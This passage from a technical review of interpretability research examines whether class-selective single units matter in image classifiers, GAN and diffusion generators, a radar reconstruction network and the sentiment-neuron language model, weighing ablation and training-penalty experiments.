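Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 networks that differed only in random seed.

| Network | Mean selectivity index, ordinary and reduced | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 and 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
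| ResNet18 | 0.35 and 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 and about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 and about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 and about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 and 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

In ResNet18, every value of $\alpha$ from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy, and −1 improved it most. Accuracy fell below that of the ordinary network only when the mean index dropped to about 0.10 or less. The 2021 version of Leavitt and Morcos's paper adds ResNet50, which gained about 1 point on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks gained no accuracy but lost little until selectivity had almost disappeared.

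These results show that, for average accuracy, these classifiers largely do not have to learn selective units. The evidence that selectivity is harmful is weaker, because it comes only from Tiny ImageNet. Many penalties improve accuracy on new images by making it harder for a network to memorize its training examples, and the penalty on selectivity may do the same. Training with a similarly strong penalty on an unrelated property would show how much of the gain comes from reducing selectivity.

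A network with a low average selectivity index can also have a few very selective units. A mean of 0.22 is possible if about a fifth of the units score 1 and the rest score 0. ResNet20's mean of 0.01 is stronger evidence that few units are very selective, because at most about 1 percent of them could score 1.

Restricting the penalty to certain layers gave results similar to those of the ablations. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. In the last three layers, the same penalty improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of $\alpha$, and made ResNet20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

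### Whether the selectivity moved to combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty and still keep its selectivity in combinations of units. Suppose one unit outputs 6 on bedrooms and 0 on waterfalls, and another does the opposite, so both have a selectivity index of 1. Training could replace them with a unit that outputs 4 on bedrooms and 2 on waterfalls, and another that outputs 2 on bedrooms and 4 on waterfalls. Each of these has an index of 0.33. But the next layer can double the first unit's output and subtract the second's, which gives 6 on bedrooms and 0 on waterfalls, the same as the original bedroom unit.

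Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two layers' responses to the same images differ. It ignores any difference that a reversible linear mixing of the units could produce, like the one in the example. If the penalty had only mixed the units, a penalized network should differ from an ordinary one no more than two penalized networks differ from each other.

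The difference was larger than the baseline for every penalty in ResNet20 and for all but the weakest in ResNet18, and it grew with the strength of the penalty. So the penalty did more than mix the units, but the comparison does not show that the lost part was selectivity. The baseline also came only from pairs of penalized networks. If ordinary networks differ more from one another, that could explain some of the extra difference.

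The other check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest mean selectivity index. They ran the search on validation images and calculated the resulting index on test images. They required a rotation because an unrestricted search would have copied the most selective direction many times. The selectivity they found was always higher than that of the units themselves, as expected from a search for the highest value. But it fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had also removed selectivity from mixtures of units.

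In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was nearly the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers' closeness to the output may counteract the penalty. This matters for the disagreement over single units because the bed unit in AlexNet and the ski resort units in VGG-16 are both in a last convolutional layer. The training experiment shows that a network can do without class-selective units there, but it may still need class-selective directions.

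### Accuracy with more selectivity

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ that Leavitt and Morcos tried, 0.1. They had expected it to either help or make no difference. At $\alpha = 5$, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25 percent, half that of the ordinary network, and ResNet20's fell even faster. Rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately, although those layers are the closest to the class scores.

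They ruled out several ways in which the reward might have damaged the networks without selectivity being to blame:

- In ResNet20, many units stopped responding to any image. A modified type of unit that cannot get stuck in this way removed the problem, but accuracy still collapsed.
- Units can score high by staying silent on nearly every image. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its units responded to over 80 percent of the images.
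- The reward might have locked each unit into whichever class it preferred at the start. In fact, nearly all the units changed their preferred class at least once, and Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they introduced the reward gradually.

A shortage of units may be part of the reason. The early layers of ResNet18 have 64 units each, so if every unit in one of them responded to a single class, at least 136 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet would have no unit in that layer.

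Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary training makes a network as selective as it can be without losing accuracy. Their ResNet18 results suggest that training can go past that point, since a network with less selectivity than usual was more accurate.

Selectivity affects accuracy on altered images as well as clean ones. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), the same two researchers tested the networks on altered images. According to a summary by Meta AI (2020), less selectivity made networks more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images that an attacker had manipulated to fool them.

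### What average accuracy leaves open

Leavitt and Morcos report accuracy over the whole test set, not class by class, so their results are open to the same objection as the 2018 finding. A 2-point loss on CIFAR-10 could come entirely from a 20-point loss on one of its ten classes. ResNet18's 2-point gain is an average over 200 classes and could hide large losses on some of them. Hooker and colleagues found this kind of uneven damage in pruned networks whose overall accuracy had barely changed.

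The penalty also acts only on class selectivity, so it has little effect on units like the sky unit described earlier, which respond to something that many classes share. Such units may be essential. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective units.

Changing how networks are trained does not show how a particular network uses its units. It would help to remove single units from a network trained with a penalty on selectivity and see whether the largest drop in accuracy on any one class is smaller than in a network trained without the penalty. The earlier result for AlexNet trained with dropout suggests that it would be.

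### Selective units in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues, who included Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why networks would learn selective units if they do not need them. They calculated the selectivity index of their ResNet-50 networks after each of 90 epochs (passes through the training images).

Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch, after about a fifth of the training images. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

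They also removed channels from the network at different epochs of training, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage a few epochs into training than at the end, although the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random channels did about the same damage at every stage, and always more than removing selective ones. Selective channels were therefore more important early in training than later, but never more important than the others.

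Ranadive and colleagues then applied the earlier study's penalty to only the early and middle layers, at the high strength of $\alpha = -20$. They started the penalty at different points in training, and trained five networks for each of the two main conditions, in which it started at epoch 0 or epoch 5.

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| from the start of training | accuracy significantly lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
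| from epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | accuracy close to that of an ordinary network |
| for the first four epochs only | accuracy lower at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |

The accuracies appear only as curves, so the exact loss of accuracy is hard to state. It depended on the strength of the penalty, and at $\alpha = -1$ the penalty made little difference. ResNet18 and ResNet34 did worse when the penalty applied from the start of training than when it began at epoch 5. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy.

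Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are a remnant of the first epoch, when the network needed them. They speculate that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so its early layers can learn crude class signals that later layers pass on. In support, they found that early and late layers respond much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards. They leave open how this helps the rest of training.

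The recovery by epoch 20 weakens the claim that the early burst of selectivity is essential. A network that lacked the burst for four epochs still caught up once the penalty was removed, although selectivity may have surged then. A strong penalty of any kind could also harm a network with random weights more than one that has already learned useful features.

Ranadive and colleagues did not penalize selectivity in the last group of layers, so their finding that suppressing it later in training does little harm does not extend to those layers. Leaving those layers unpenalized may also be why their networks tolerated a penalty of −20, when Leavitt and Morcos had seen serious damage from much weaker ones. Throughout training, removing selective channels from the last group did more harm than removing random ones.

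They came closest to a class-level result when they counted how often the network predicted each class. In the first epochs, networks trained with either the penalty or the reward predicted a few classes too often, but this imbalance later disappeared. They did this count for two networks and did not measure the accuracy of each class.

### A claim that an ablation could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) draw on the training experiments to suggest that class selectivity in single units may be "a red herring" for researchers trying to understand how networks work. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what image classifiers in general require, but less so if the aim is to learn why one particular classifier fails on bedrooms, because that classifier may depend on its bed unit even if other classifiers have no such unit.

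The paper is more useful on how to test such a claim. Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to disprove. A better hypothesis predicts that such neurons exist, but finding them would not show that they matter. A still better one predicts that removing them lowers test accuracy.

The strongest test is to predict which images the network will do worse on after units are removed, and by how much. If single units matter, removing a unit selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective the unit is. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing the combination that represents curves should lower accuracy on those images more than removing any single unit.

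Zhou and colleagues had already run part of this test in 2018, measuring the damage to each class and comparing single units with random directions. Random directions are a weak comparison because they are not chosen to represent anything. A fairer test of the bed unit would compare it with the combination of units that responds best to beds.

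## Removing trees, doors and windows from generated images

If a unit in a network that generates images helps to produce trees, removing it should leave fewer trees in the pictures. Bau and colleagues tested this in *GAN Dissection*, and some of the same researchers returned to it in the 2020 paper that also describes the ski resort units.

### How a GAN produces an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as photographs. This training needs no labels. After training, the generator makes a new image from each new list of random numbers without the discriminator.

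Both papers use the Progressive GAN design. Its generator starts from 512 random numbers, which the first layers turn into 512 feature maps of 4 by 4 positions. Later layers repeatedly double the resolution until the image is 256 by 256 pixels. Each generator learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as 1.26 million pictures of churches. Most experiments change units in the fourth layer, which has 512 maps of 8 by 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

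A lamp unit in a classifier activates because the photograph contains a lamp, but a lamp unit in a generator activates before the image exists, so it may help produce the lamp.

Bau and colleagues used the concept match to find candidate units, with a second network marking the objects in generated images. Units that match objects are most common in the middle layers. One unit in a dining room generator has a match of 0.34 with tables, although the tables differ in color, material and viewpoint. In the same layer as this unit, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In one layer of a living room generator, 65 of 512 match sofas.

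The labels seem reliable for units that people find easy to describe. In the living room generator, at least half of the human annotators used the same word for 201 of the 512 units, but annotators did not agree on a description for the other 311. The automatic method gave 154 of the 201 units a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels.

### The average causal effect

To measure how much a set of units contributes to an object, Bau and colleagues generate the same images with the units forced on and with the units set to zero, and compare how much of each picture the object covers:

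$$\text{average causal effect} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{on})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{off})]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

Here $s_c$ marks the pixels that show object $c$, $x_{on}$ and $x_{off}$ are the two altered images, $x$ is the unaltered one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many images and positions. If trees cover 20 percent of the pixels in unaltered images, 26 percent with the units on and 8 percent with them off, the effect is (26 − 8) / 20 = 0.9. A set of door units would also have an effect of 0.9 if doors cover 1 percent of the pixels in unaltered images, 1.2 percent with the units on and 0.3 percent with them off. Dividing by the object's area in unaltered images makes the effects for common and rare objects comparable.

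Forcing a unit on means setting it to the average value it takes where the object appears. When Bau and colleagues evaluate a set of units, they switch the units off across the whole map but force them on at one position at a time.

The score combines a test of whether the units are necessary for producing the object with a test of whether they are sufficient, so a high score can come mostly from either. In the tree example, switching the units off removes 12 points of tree area and forcing them on adds 6. A set of units that removed none when switched off and added 18 points when forced on would get the same score, although the generator could produce all its usual trees without them.

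Finding the best set is difficult because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues therefore give each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move it from its normal value (0) to fully on or fully off (1). They adjust all 512 numbers together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large numbers, and then select the 20 units with the highest numbers.

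The search depends partly on the concept match, since each unit's starting number is proportional to its match with the object. Half of the sampled positions contain the object, and the other half are places where it would appear if every unit were forced on. Without this sampling, most positions in a search for door units would be sky or grass.

### Trees and the buildings behind them

For the best-known result, in the 2020 work, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the fourth layer of the church generator by how well they matched trees, rather than using this search. They then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The images looked about as realistic as before, and other objects such as buildings did not change.

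Unlike in the ski resort experiment, the researchers first chose units that matched an object and then measured the damage from removing them. The result is therefore direct evidence that units selective for an object can matter a great deal for generating it.

The tree-removal result would be stronger with a control, but the main text gives no figure for removing 20 random units from the church generator. Nearly half of the tree area remained after the tree units were removed, so other units must also contribute to trees.

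Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows, including parts of buildings that trees hide. But the later layers may instead fill the gap only after the removal, because a wall is the most likely thing to appear beside other walls. Comparing the activity of building units at a tree's location before and after the removal could help decide between these explanations.

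Another experiment in *GAN Dissection* does include a random control. Some units are active where generated images contain visible flaws. Bau and colleagues identified 20 of these units by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. They then measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of photographs and is lower for more realistic images.

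| Units removed | Fréchet Inception Distance | How often people preferred the altered image to the original |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.16 | – |
| 20 units linked to flaws | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Removing random units made no measurable difference. Removing the flawed units produced a much larger improvement than Kanda and colleagues got by removing selective units from a classifier. But the test used 10,000 images in which the flawed units were especially active, so the gain on ordinary images is probably smaller.

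### Objects that twenty units cannot remove

In a generator of conference rooms, the search found the set of 20 units with the greatest causal effect on each of several objects. Switching off these sets removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

How completely an object disappears also depends on the kind of scene. Bau and colleagues removed 20 window units from generators of five kinds of scene, and in some of them the windows only shrank, became fewer or turned into similar objects such as paintings. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms.

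Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. They point out that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, and chairs are almost essential to a conference room.

Removing a fixed number of units could produce the same pattern. If 60 units contribute to chairs and 25 to curtains, removing 20 of each leaves two thirds of the chair units but only a fifth of the curtain units. These numbers are plausible, since other generators have 31 table units and 65 sofa units. One could test between the two explanations by removing units until an object disappears, then comparing the number removed with the number that match the object.

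A single unit can matter even less. Bau and colleagues (2020) describe unit 314 in the fifth layer of a kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows. Its peak activity predicts with 78.2 percent accuracy whether an image will contain a large window. Yet the generator often produces large windows while the unit is inactive, and they conclude that other units could also produce them. So generators also seem to have redundant units.

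### Doors on buildings but not on trees

Bau and colleagues also tested whether units are enough to produce an object. They chose 20 door units in the church generator and forced them on at one position. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, style and orientation fitted the wall around it, although the intervention was the same every time. The effect was strongest where there was already a window. On trees or in the sky, forcing the same units on almost never produced a door.

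The 2018 paper chose the units by causal effect and set them to their average value on doors, while the 2020 paper chose them by concept match and set each to the level it exceeds only 1 percent of the time. Both found the same dependence on the surroundings, so it is unlikely that one particular choice of units or values produced it.

Forcing the door units on therefore adds a door only where other units are already producing a building. Similarly, the bed unit in the earlier hypothetical case gives the label "bedroom" only together with an indoor unit.

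To see where the door signal gets lost, Bau and colleagues followed a small change in the fourth layer through the rest of the generator. The change grows until it peaks at the twelfth layer. By the fourteenth, it is larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They do not explain how the later layers weaken it.

### Whether generators depend more on their units

Removing 20 units from the classifier in the 2020 paper made it miss an estimated nine tenths of the ski resorts it had recognized, whereas removing 20 tree units from the generator removed about half of the tree area. The comparison is biased toward a larger effect in the classifier, because the researchers chose its units for the damage their removal caused. Still, it gives no sign that generators depend more on a few units than classifiers do, even though the generator results look much more dramatic than the finding that selective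 units matter no more than others to a classifier.

Removing units seems to have a larger effect in a generator partly because of several differences in measurement. One is that Bau and colleagues counted only trees. If they had averaged the loss over all 335 kinds of object that their marking network recognizes, and no other kind had changed, the 53.3 percent loss would have shrunk to about 0.16 percent. Averaging over all classes hides the effect of removing AlexNet's waterfall unit in the same way.

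Another difference is that Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time when they compared selectivity with damage, while the generator experiments removed 20 together. The example of unit 314 suggests that removing single units from a generator would often have little effect as well.

Measuring an object's area can reveal partial damage that checking a predicted label would miss. If four units each produce a quarter of the trees in a picture, removing one takes away a quarter of the tree area. In the earlier example of four bed units, removing one left accuracy unchanged. But Morcos and colleagues measured loss, which also changes gradually, and still found little effect. A gradual measure doesn't help much if researchers average it over all classes.

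In the generator experiments, researchers also measure the same object that the units match, so they remove tree units and count trees. In the classifier, they remove a unit that responds to beds and count correct "bedroom" answers, but a bedroom photograph usually offers other evidence, such as pillows, lamps and curtains. If Bau and colleagues had removed the tree units and checked whether the picture still showed a church, the effect would probably have been small.

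The last reason is that the networks receive different inputs. A classifier receives a complete photograph, so when one unit is missing, the other units still respond to everything else in it. A Progressive GAN receives only random numbers. Once the tree units are off, nothing outside the network indicates that there should be a tree, and the later layers can use only the remaining 492 maps.

This difference may matter less than it seems. The remaining maps can still carry information about the missing object, because the same random numbers determine all of them. They also carry information about the object's surroundings, and if Bau and colleagues are right about bedroom windows, later layers can produce an object because that kind of scene usually contains one. The generator could then use context to make up for the removed units, as a classifier uses the rest of a photograph.

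| Possible reason | Concerns | How to make the comparison fair |
|---|---|---|
| The measure counts one object | measurement | measure one class in the classifier |
| Researchers remove 20 units at once | measurement | remove equal numbers from both networks |
| Area changes gradually and labels flip | measurement | record the probability of the class |
| The measure is the concept the units match | measurement | ask both networks about the same object |
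| The classifier has other evidence in its input | network | hide the other evidence |

One experiment could compare a generator with a discriminative network using the same measure, the same number of removals and the same way of choosing units. The discriminative network would mark the trees in photographs, so researchers could measure its output in tree pixels, as they do for a generator. They could choose the 20 units that best match trees in a layer of each network, remove one, five and then all 20, and compare the share of tree pixels lost. If the generator still lost far more, the difference would have to come from the networks themselves.

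Researchers could test directly whether the surroundings in a photograph make up for missing tree units by covering everything except the trees. If the surroundings do compensate, removing those units should lower accuracy more when the surroundings are hidden.

### Single channels for gray hair and smiles

Later generators give stronger examples of single units with clear effects. StyleGAN2 first turns random numbers into style parameters, each of which sets how strongly one feature map varies, so changing one parameter strengthens or weakens a single channel. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) tested what these channels control in generators of faces, bedrooms and cars.

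For each of 26 facial attributes, such as a smile or gray hair, they used an existing classifier to find 1,000 generated faces that clearly showed it. They ranked the channels by how consistently their values in these faces differed from the average, then examined the top 30 by eye. For 16 of the 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of those it was the top-ranked channel. They found only one such channel for gray hair and one for black hair, but several for less specific attributes such as bangs.

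The other ten attributes had no such channel. They include looking young, being chubby and having high cheekbones, which involve many parts of the face at once. The counts depend partly on the researchers' judgment of what a changed face shows.

Wu and colleagues also looked for channels that act on one region of the image. They counted a channel as local if it mainly affected the same region, such as the hair or the mouth, in most of 1,000 images. The share varied widely between generators:

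| Generator | Channels tested | Local channels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

A face generator always places the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, which may make it easier for a channel to specialize. The three generators also produce images at different resolutions, so the kind of scene may not be the only cause.

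These experiments test whether changing a channel is enough to change an attribute, not whether the generator needs that channel to produce the attribute. If turning up one channel makes a person's hair gray, the generator might still produce gray hair without that channel, just as the kitchen generator produces windows without unit 314. The matching ablation would set the gray hair channel to a fixed value and count how many people still have gray hair over many images.

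### Neurons that trigger memorized images

Unlike GANs, the diffusion models behind many text-to-image systems start with an image of pure noise and remove a little of the noise at each step, guided by a written prompt. Sometimes a prompt that appeared in the training data makes the model reproduce the matching training picture almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) traced the copying of memorized images to single neurons in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The researchers used 500 prompts known to trigger memorized images and searched the layers that pass information from the prompt to the image. For each prompt, they switched off neurons with unusually high or low activity until the copying stopped. They then switched these neurons back on one at a time and kept on their list only those whose return brought the copying back.

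Exact copies depended on a median of four neurons. Switching off a single neuron was enough to stop the copying for 28 prompts, and switching off five or fewer was enough for two thirds of the exact copies. Images that copied only a general layout depended on a median of 21 neurons.

Removing the neurons lowered the similarity between generated images and the originals from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. After the targeted removal, the images still fitted their prompts about as well as before, and overall image quality barely changed even when Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off 750 neurons.

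They chose these neurons for their effect, so a large effect is less surprising than it is for the tree units. But they chose the neurons and measured the result with different starting noise, so the neurons are unlikely to have mattered only for a few particular runs.

Most of these neurons are tied to particular pictures, but some have a broader role. In the first layer that Hintersdorf and colleagues searched, one neuron is associated with pictures of people and another with podcast covers, and together they account for 17 percent of the exactly copied images in the set. The experiment shows that these two neurons matter for reproducing certain memorized pictures, but not that the model needs them to draw people, so it doesn't make them the diffusion model's equivalent of tree units. The researchers leave the search for neurons that produce whole concepts to later work.

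They also caution that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. The later paper *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) supports this distinction. It found that removing such neurons conceals memorized images rather than erasing them, because the model can still produce them from other inputs. So the network needed the neuron to produce the image from one input, but a generator that takes text can have other inputs that lead to the same image.

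Stable Diffusion turns each prompt into a list of vectors, with some for the words, one that marks the end of the text, and padding that fills the remaining space. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that the word vectors contribute little when the model reproduces a memorized image. The end marker has a much stronger influence, and the padding amplifies it because it largely duplicates the marker. This may partly explain why removing so few neurons can block the copying. If most of the signal arrives as near-copies of one vector, a neuron that responds strongly to that vector could pass on much of it.

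### Rebuilding a radar image without the selective neurons

The radar study described earlier gives reason to doubt that selective units always matter in networks that produce images. Singh and Krishna used a network that receives a quarter of a radar image and reconstructs the rest, and scored it by the correlation between the reconstructed pixels and the true scene. On one set of test scenes, speckle lowered this correlation from 0.95 to 0.68.

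Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons made the reconstruction worse by 2.5 percent of that loss. The 64 neurons that did help were chosen by their estimated effect, and all came from the first layer of this kind in the network. On a further set of scenes, they recovered 44.7 percent of the loss, while another 64 neurons from the same layer, chosen because speckle changed their activity most, recovered 29.1 percent. Three random sets recovered between 0.2 and 5.1 percent.

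When Singh and Krishna restored the 64 neurons but held the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5 percent of the improvement remained, so the gain depended little on changes in the selective neurons.

They also tested whether any large change to the 64 neurons would help. Inserting clean values from a different scene, with the size of the change matched, made the reconstruction worse. So these neurons carry information about the particular scene, which would explain why correcting them helps. On clean images, replacing their values with the average lowered the correlation by 0.042, while doing the same to control sets changed it by less than 0.002.

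This doesn't contradict the tree result, because Bau and colleagues removed tree units and measured trees, whereas Singh and Krishna corrected speckle neurons and measured the scene underneath the speckle. The equivalent experiment in the church generator would change the tree units and measure the quality of the buildings. The radar network also receives part of an image, so it can use other evidence, as a classifier can. And holding a neuron at its noisy value keeps its contribution, whereas ablation removes it.

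Singh and Krishna tested generation and classification on the same network, so their study is still useful for comparing the two. They trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to recognize 19 types of land cover. Added speckle lowered its average score across these types from 47.75 to 28.22 out of 100. Restoring the entire first layer of neurons recovered about a fifth of that loss. Restoring the 64 neurons that had helped reconstruction changed the score by −0.19 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Restoring another 64, chosen for their estimated effect on classification, did no better.

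One would expect this if a few units matter more to producing an image than to labeling one. But the classifier worked from the whole image, while the reconstruction started from only a quarter of it, so the difference could come from how much of the image was available rather than from the task. Singh and Krishna raise the same concern. Running the classifier on the same quarter of each image would be a simple way to check.

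## The sentiment neuron in generation and in classification

The units a language model uses to generate text can also serve as input to a classifier, so generation and classification can be compared within one network. The best-known case is a unit that tracks whether a product review is favorable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found that this unit could classify reviews almost by itself, and that fixing its value changed the sentiment of the text the network wrote. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, later found that a classifier did nearly as well without the unit.

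### A unit that tracks sentiment

Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. A recurrent network processes text in steps and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next that summarizes the text so far. This network's list had 4,096 numbers, one per unit. At each step, the network predicted the next byte, which in English is nearly always a single character.

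To find out what the network had learned, the researchers ran it over labeled reviews and recorded all 4,096 values at the end of each one. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. One unit stood out, and its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

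A classifier that used only this unit, with a cutoff between the peaks, labeled 92.30 percent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The paper's conference submission, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), adds a second network trained with nearly the same settings. That network's best single unit reached 92.42 percent, so the first unit was probably not an accident of one training run.

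Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent to suggest that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Their employer OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, likewise credits it with "almost all of the sentiment signal". But the gap measures only what the other units add once the classifier has this one. Other units could hold the same information and still add nothing.

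### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 at every step. The reviews written at 1 were favorable. At −1, every sampled review contained negative sentences, although some contained positive ones too. They suggest that the positive sentences reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

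The negative samples are better evidence than the positive ones, because a network trained mostly on praise would probably write favorable reviews without any intervention. The paper includes no samples from the unaltered network for comparison. It prints only a handful of positive and negative samples, and it doesn't report how many reviews had the intended sentiment or what happens when other units are held fixed. The samples make it likely that the unit can steer the text, but they don't show how reliably.

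### Leaving the unit out of a classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest used the network weights Radford and colleagues released. They also trained their own version, which had a similar unit with the opposite sign. On four collections of reviews, they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone.

| Collection | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
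|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| CR (product reviews) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Leaving the unit out lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the unit can hinder a classifier. A gain that small is weak evidence for their conclusion. The reported percentages fit SST's standard test set of 1,821 sentences, where the gain equals two more sentences classified correctly.

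The third column depends on refitting, since Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after leaving the unit out. A hypothetical classifier with two units shows why this matters. Both units output 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, and the classifier gives the label "positive" when

$$0.9\,s + 0.1\,t - 0.5 > 0$$

Here $s$ is the output of the sentiment unit and $t$ is the output of the other unit. A positive review scores 0.5 and a negative one −0.5, so the classifier labels every review correctly. If $s$ is set to zero with the weights fixed, a positive review scores −0.4, and the classifier labels everything negative. Its accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 100% to 50%. If the classifier is refitted after the removal, it can give $t$ a weight of 1 and label every review correctly again.

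Donnelly and Roegiest do not report what happens when the unit is removed and the original classifier's other weights stay the same. Because that classifier gives the unit a large weight, accuracy would probably fall by much more than 0.66 points.

They also removed the unit only from the recorded values, while the network ran with it switched on. In a recurrent network, each step's values depend on those of the step before, so other units may have carried information that came from the sentiment unit. The experiment therefore tests whether the rest of the layer contains information about sentiment. Only ablating the unit in the running network would show whether the network could have worked out the sentiment without it.

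The rest of the layer clearly contains sentiment information. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 units chosen at random from the layer's 4,096, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. Only about 2.4 percent of such random sets include the sentiment unit, so that unit can't explain the result.

A classifier can get a strong sentiment signal by combining many weak units, even if none of them is a copy of the sentiment unit. Suppose 100 units each gave the right sentiment 60 percent of the time, and their errors were independent. A majority vote among them would be right about 98 percent of the time, although no single unit would look like a sentiment detector. The errors of real units are correlated, so the gain from combining them is smaller, but the combined signal can still be strong.

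How much one unit stands out also depends on whether the classifier uses each unit's last value or its average over the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest used averages, the classifier spread its weight over more units. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of the SST test sentences cut the accuracy of the classifier that used the last values of all units from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, close to guessing, but did not lower the accuracy of the classifier that used averages.

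### Why both results can hold

Fixing the unit's value tests whether it is enough to steer the text, and leaving it out tests whether a classifier needs it. Like either of the two bed units described earlier, the unit can be enough to produce an effect even when the network can do without it. The two studies also used different outputs. The generated text comes from the network's own output layer, whose weights stayed fixed after training, while the sentiment labels come from a classifier that researchers added later and could refit.

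| Output measured | Unit held at a chosen value | Unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of generated text | follows the unit in the printed samples | no test |
| Labels from a refitted classifier | no test | accuracy falls by 0.66 points at most |
| Labels from the original classifier | no test | no test |

The most useful missing experiment would be to switch the unit off while the network generates reviews, then count the favorable and unfavorable ones. Reviews might drift between praise and complaint if the unit were the network's only record of sentiment, but would stay as consistent as before if other units also recorded it. Switching off random units would provide a control, and the rise in the network's prediction error would show whether it needs the unit for the task it was trained on.

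The replacement value would need some care. The unit's values at the end of reviews form two peaks with few values between them, so setting the unit to its mean could put the network in an unusual state instead of a neutral one.

Until someone runs this experiment, we cannot conclude from the sentiment neuron that a network depends more on single units when it generates than when its activity is used to classify, because the two studies differ in both the task and what they did to the unit.

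### Units selected for linguistic properties

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, seem to have found the opposite of Donnelly and Roegiest. They studied recurrent networks that translate text or predict the next word, and found single units that respond to month names, to negation or to a word's position in the sentence. They ranked the units in two ways:

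- The linguistic ranking uses a classifier that predicts a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the units' values. Units with larger weights in the classifier rank higher.
- The cross-model ranking uses three networks trained on different data. A unit ranks higher if its activity closely matches that of some unit in another network, on the theory that networks learn the important units repeatedly.

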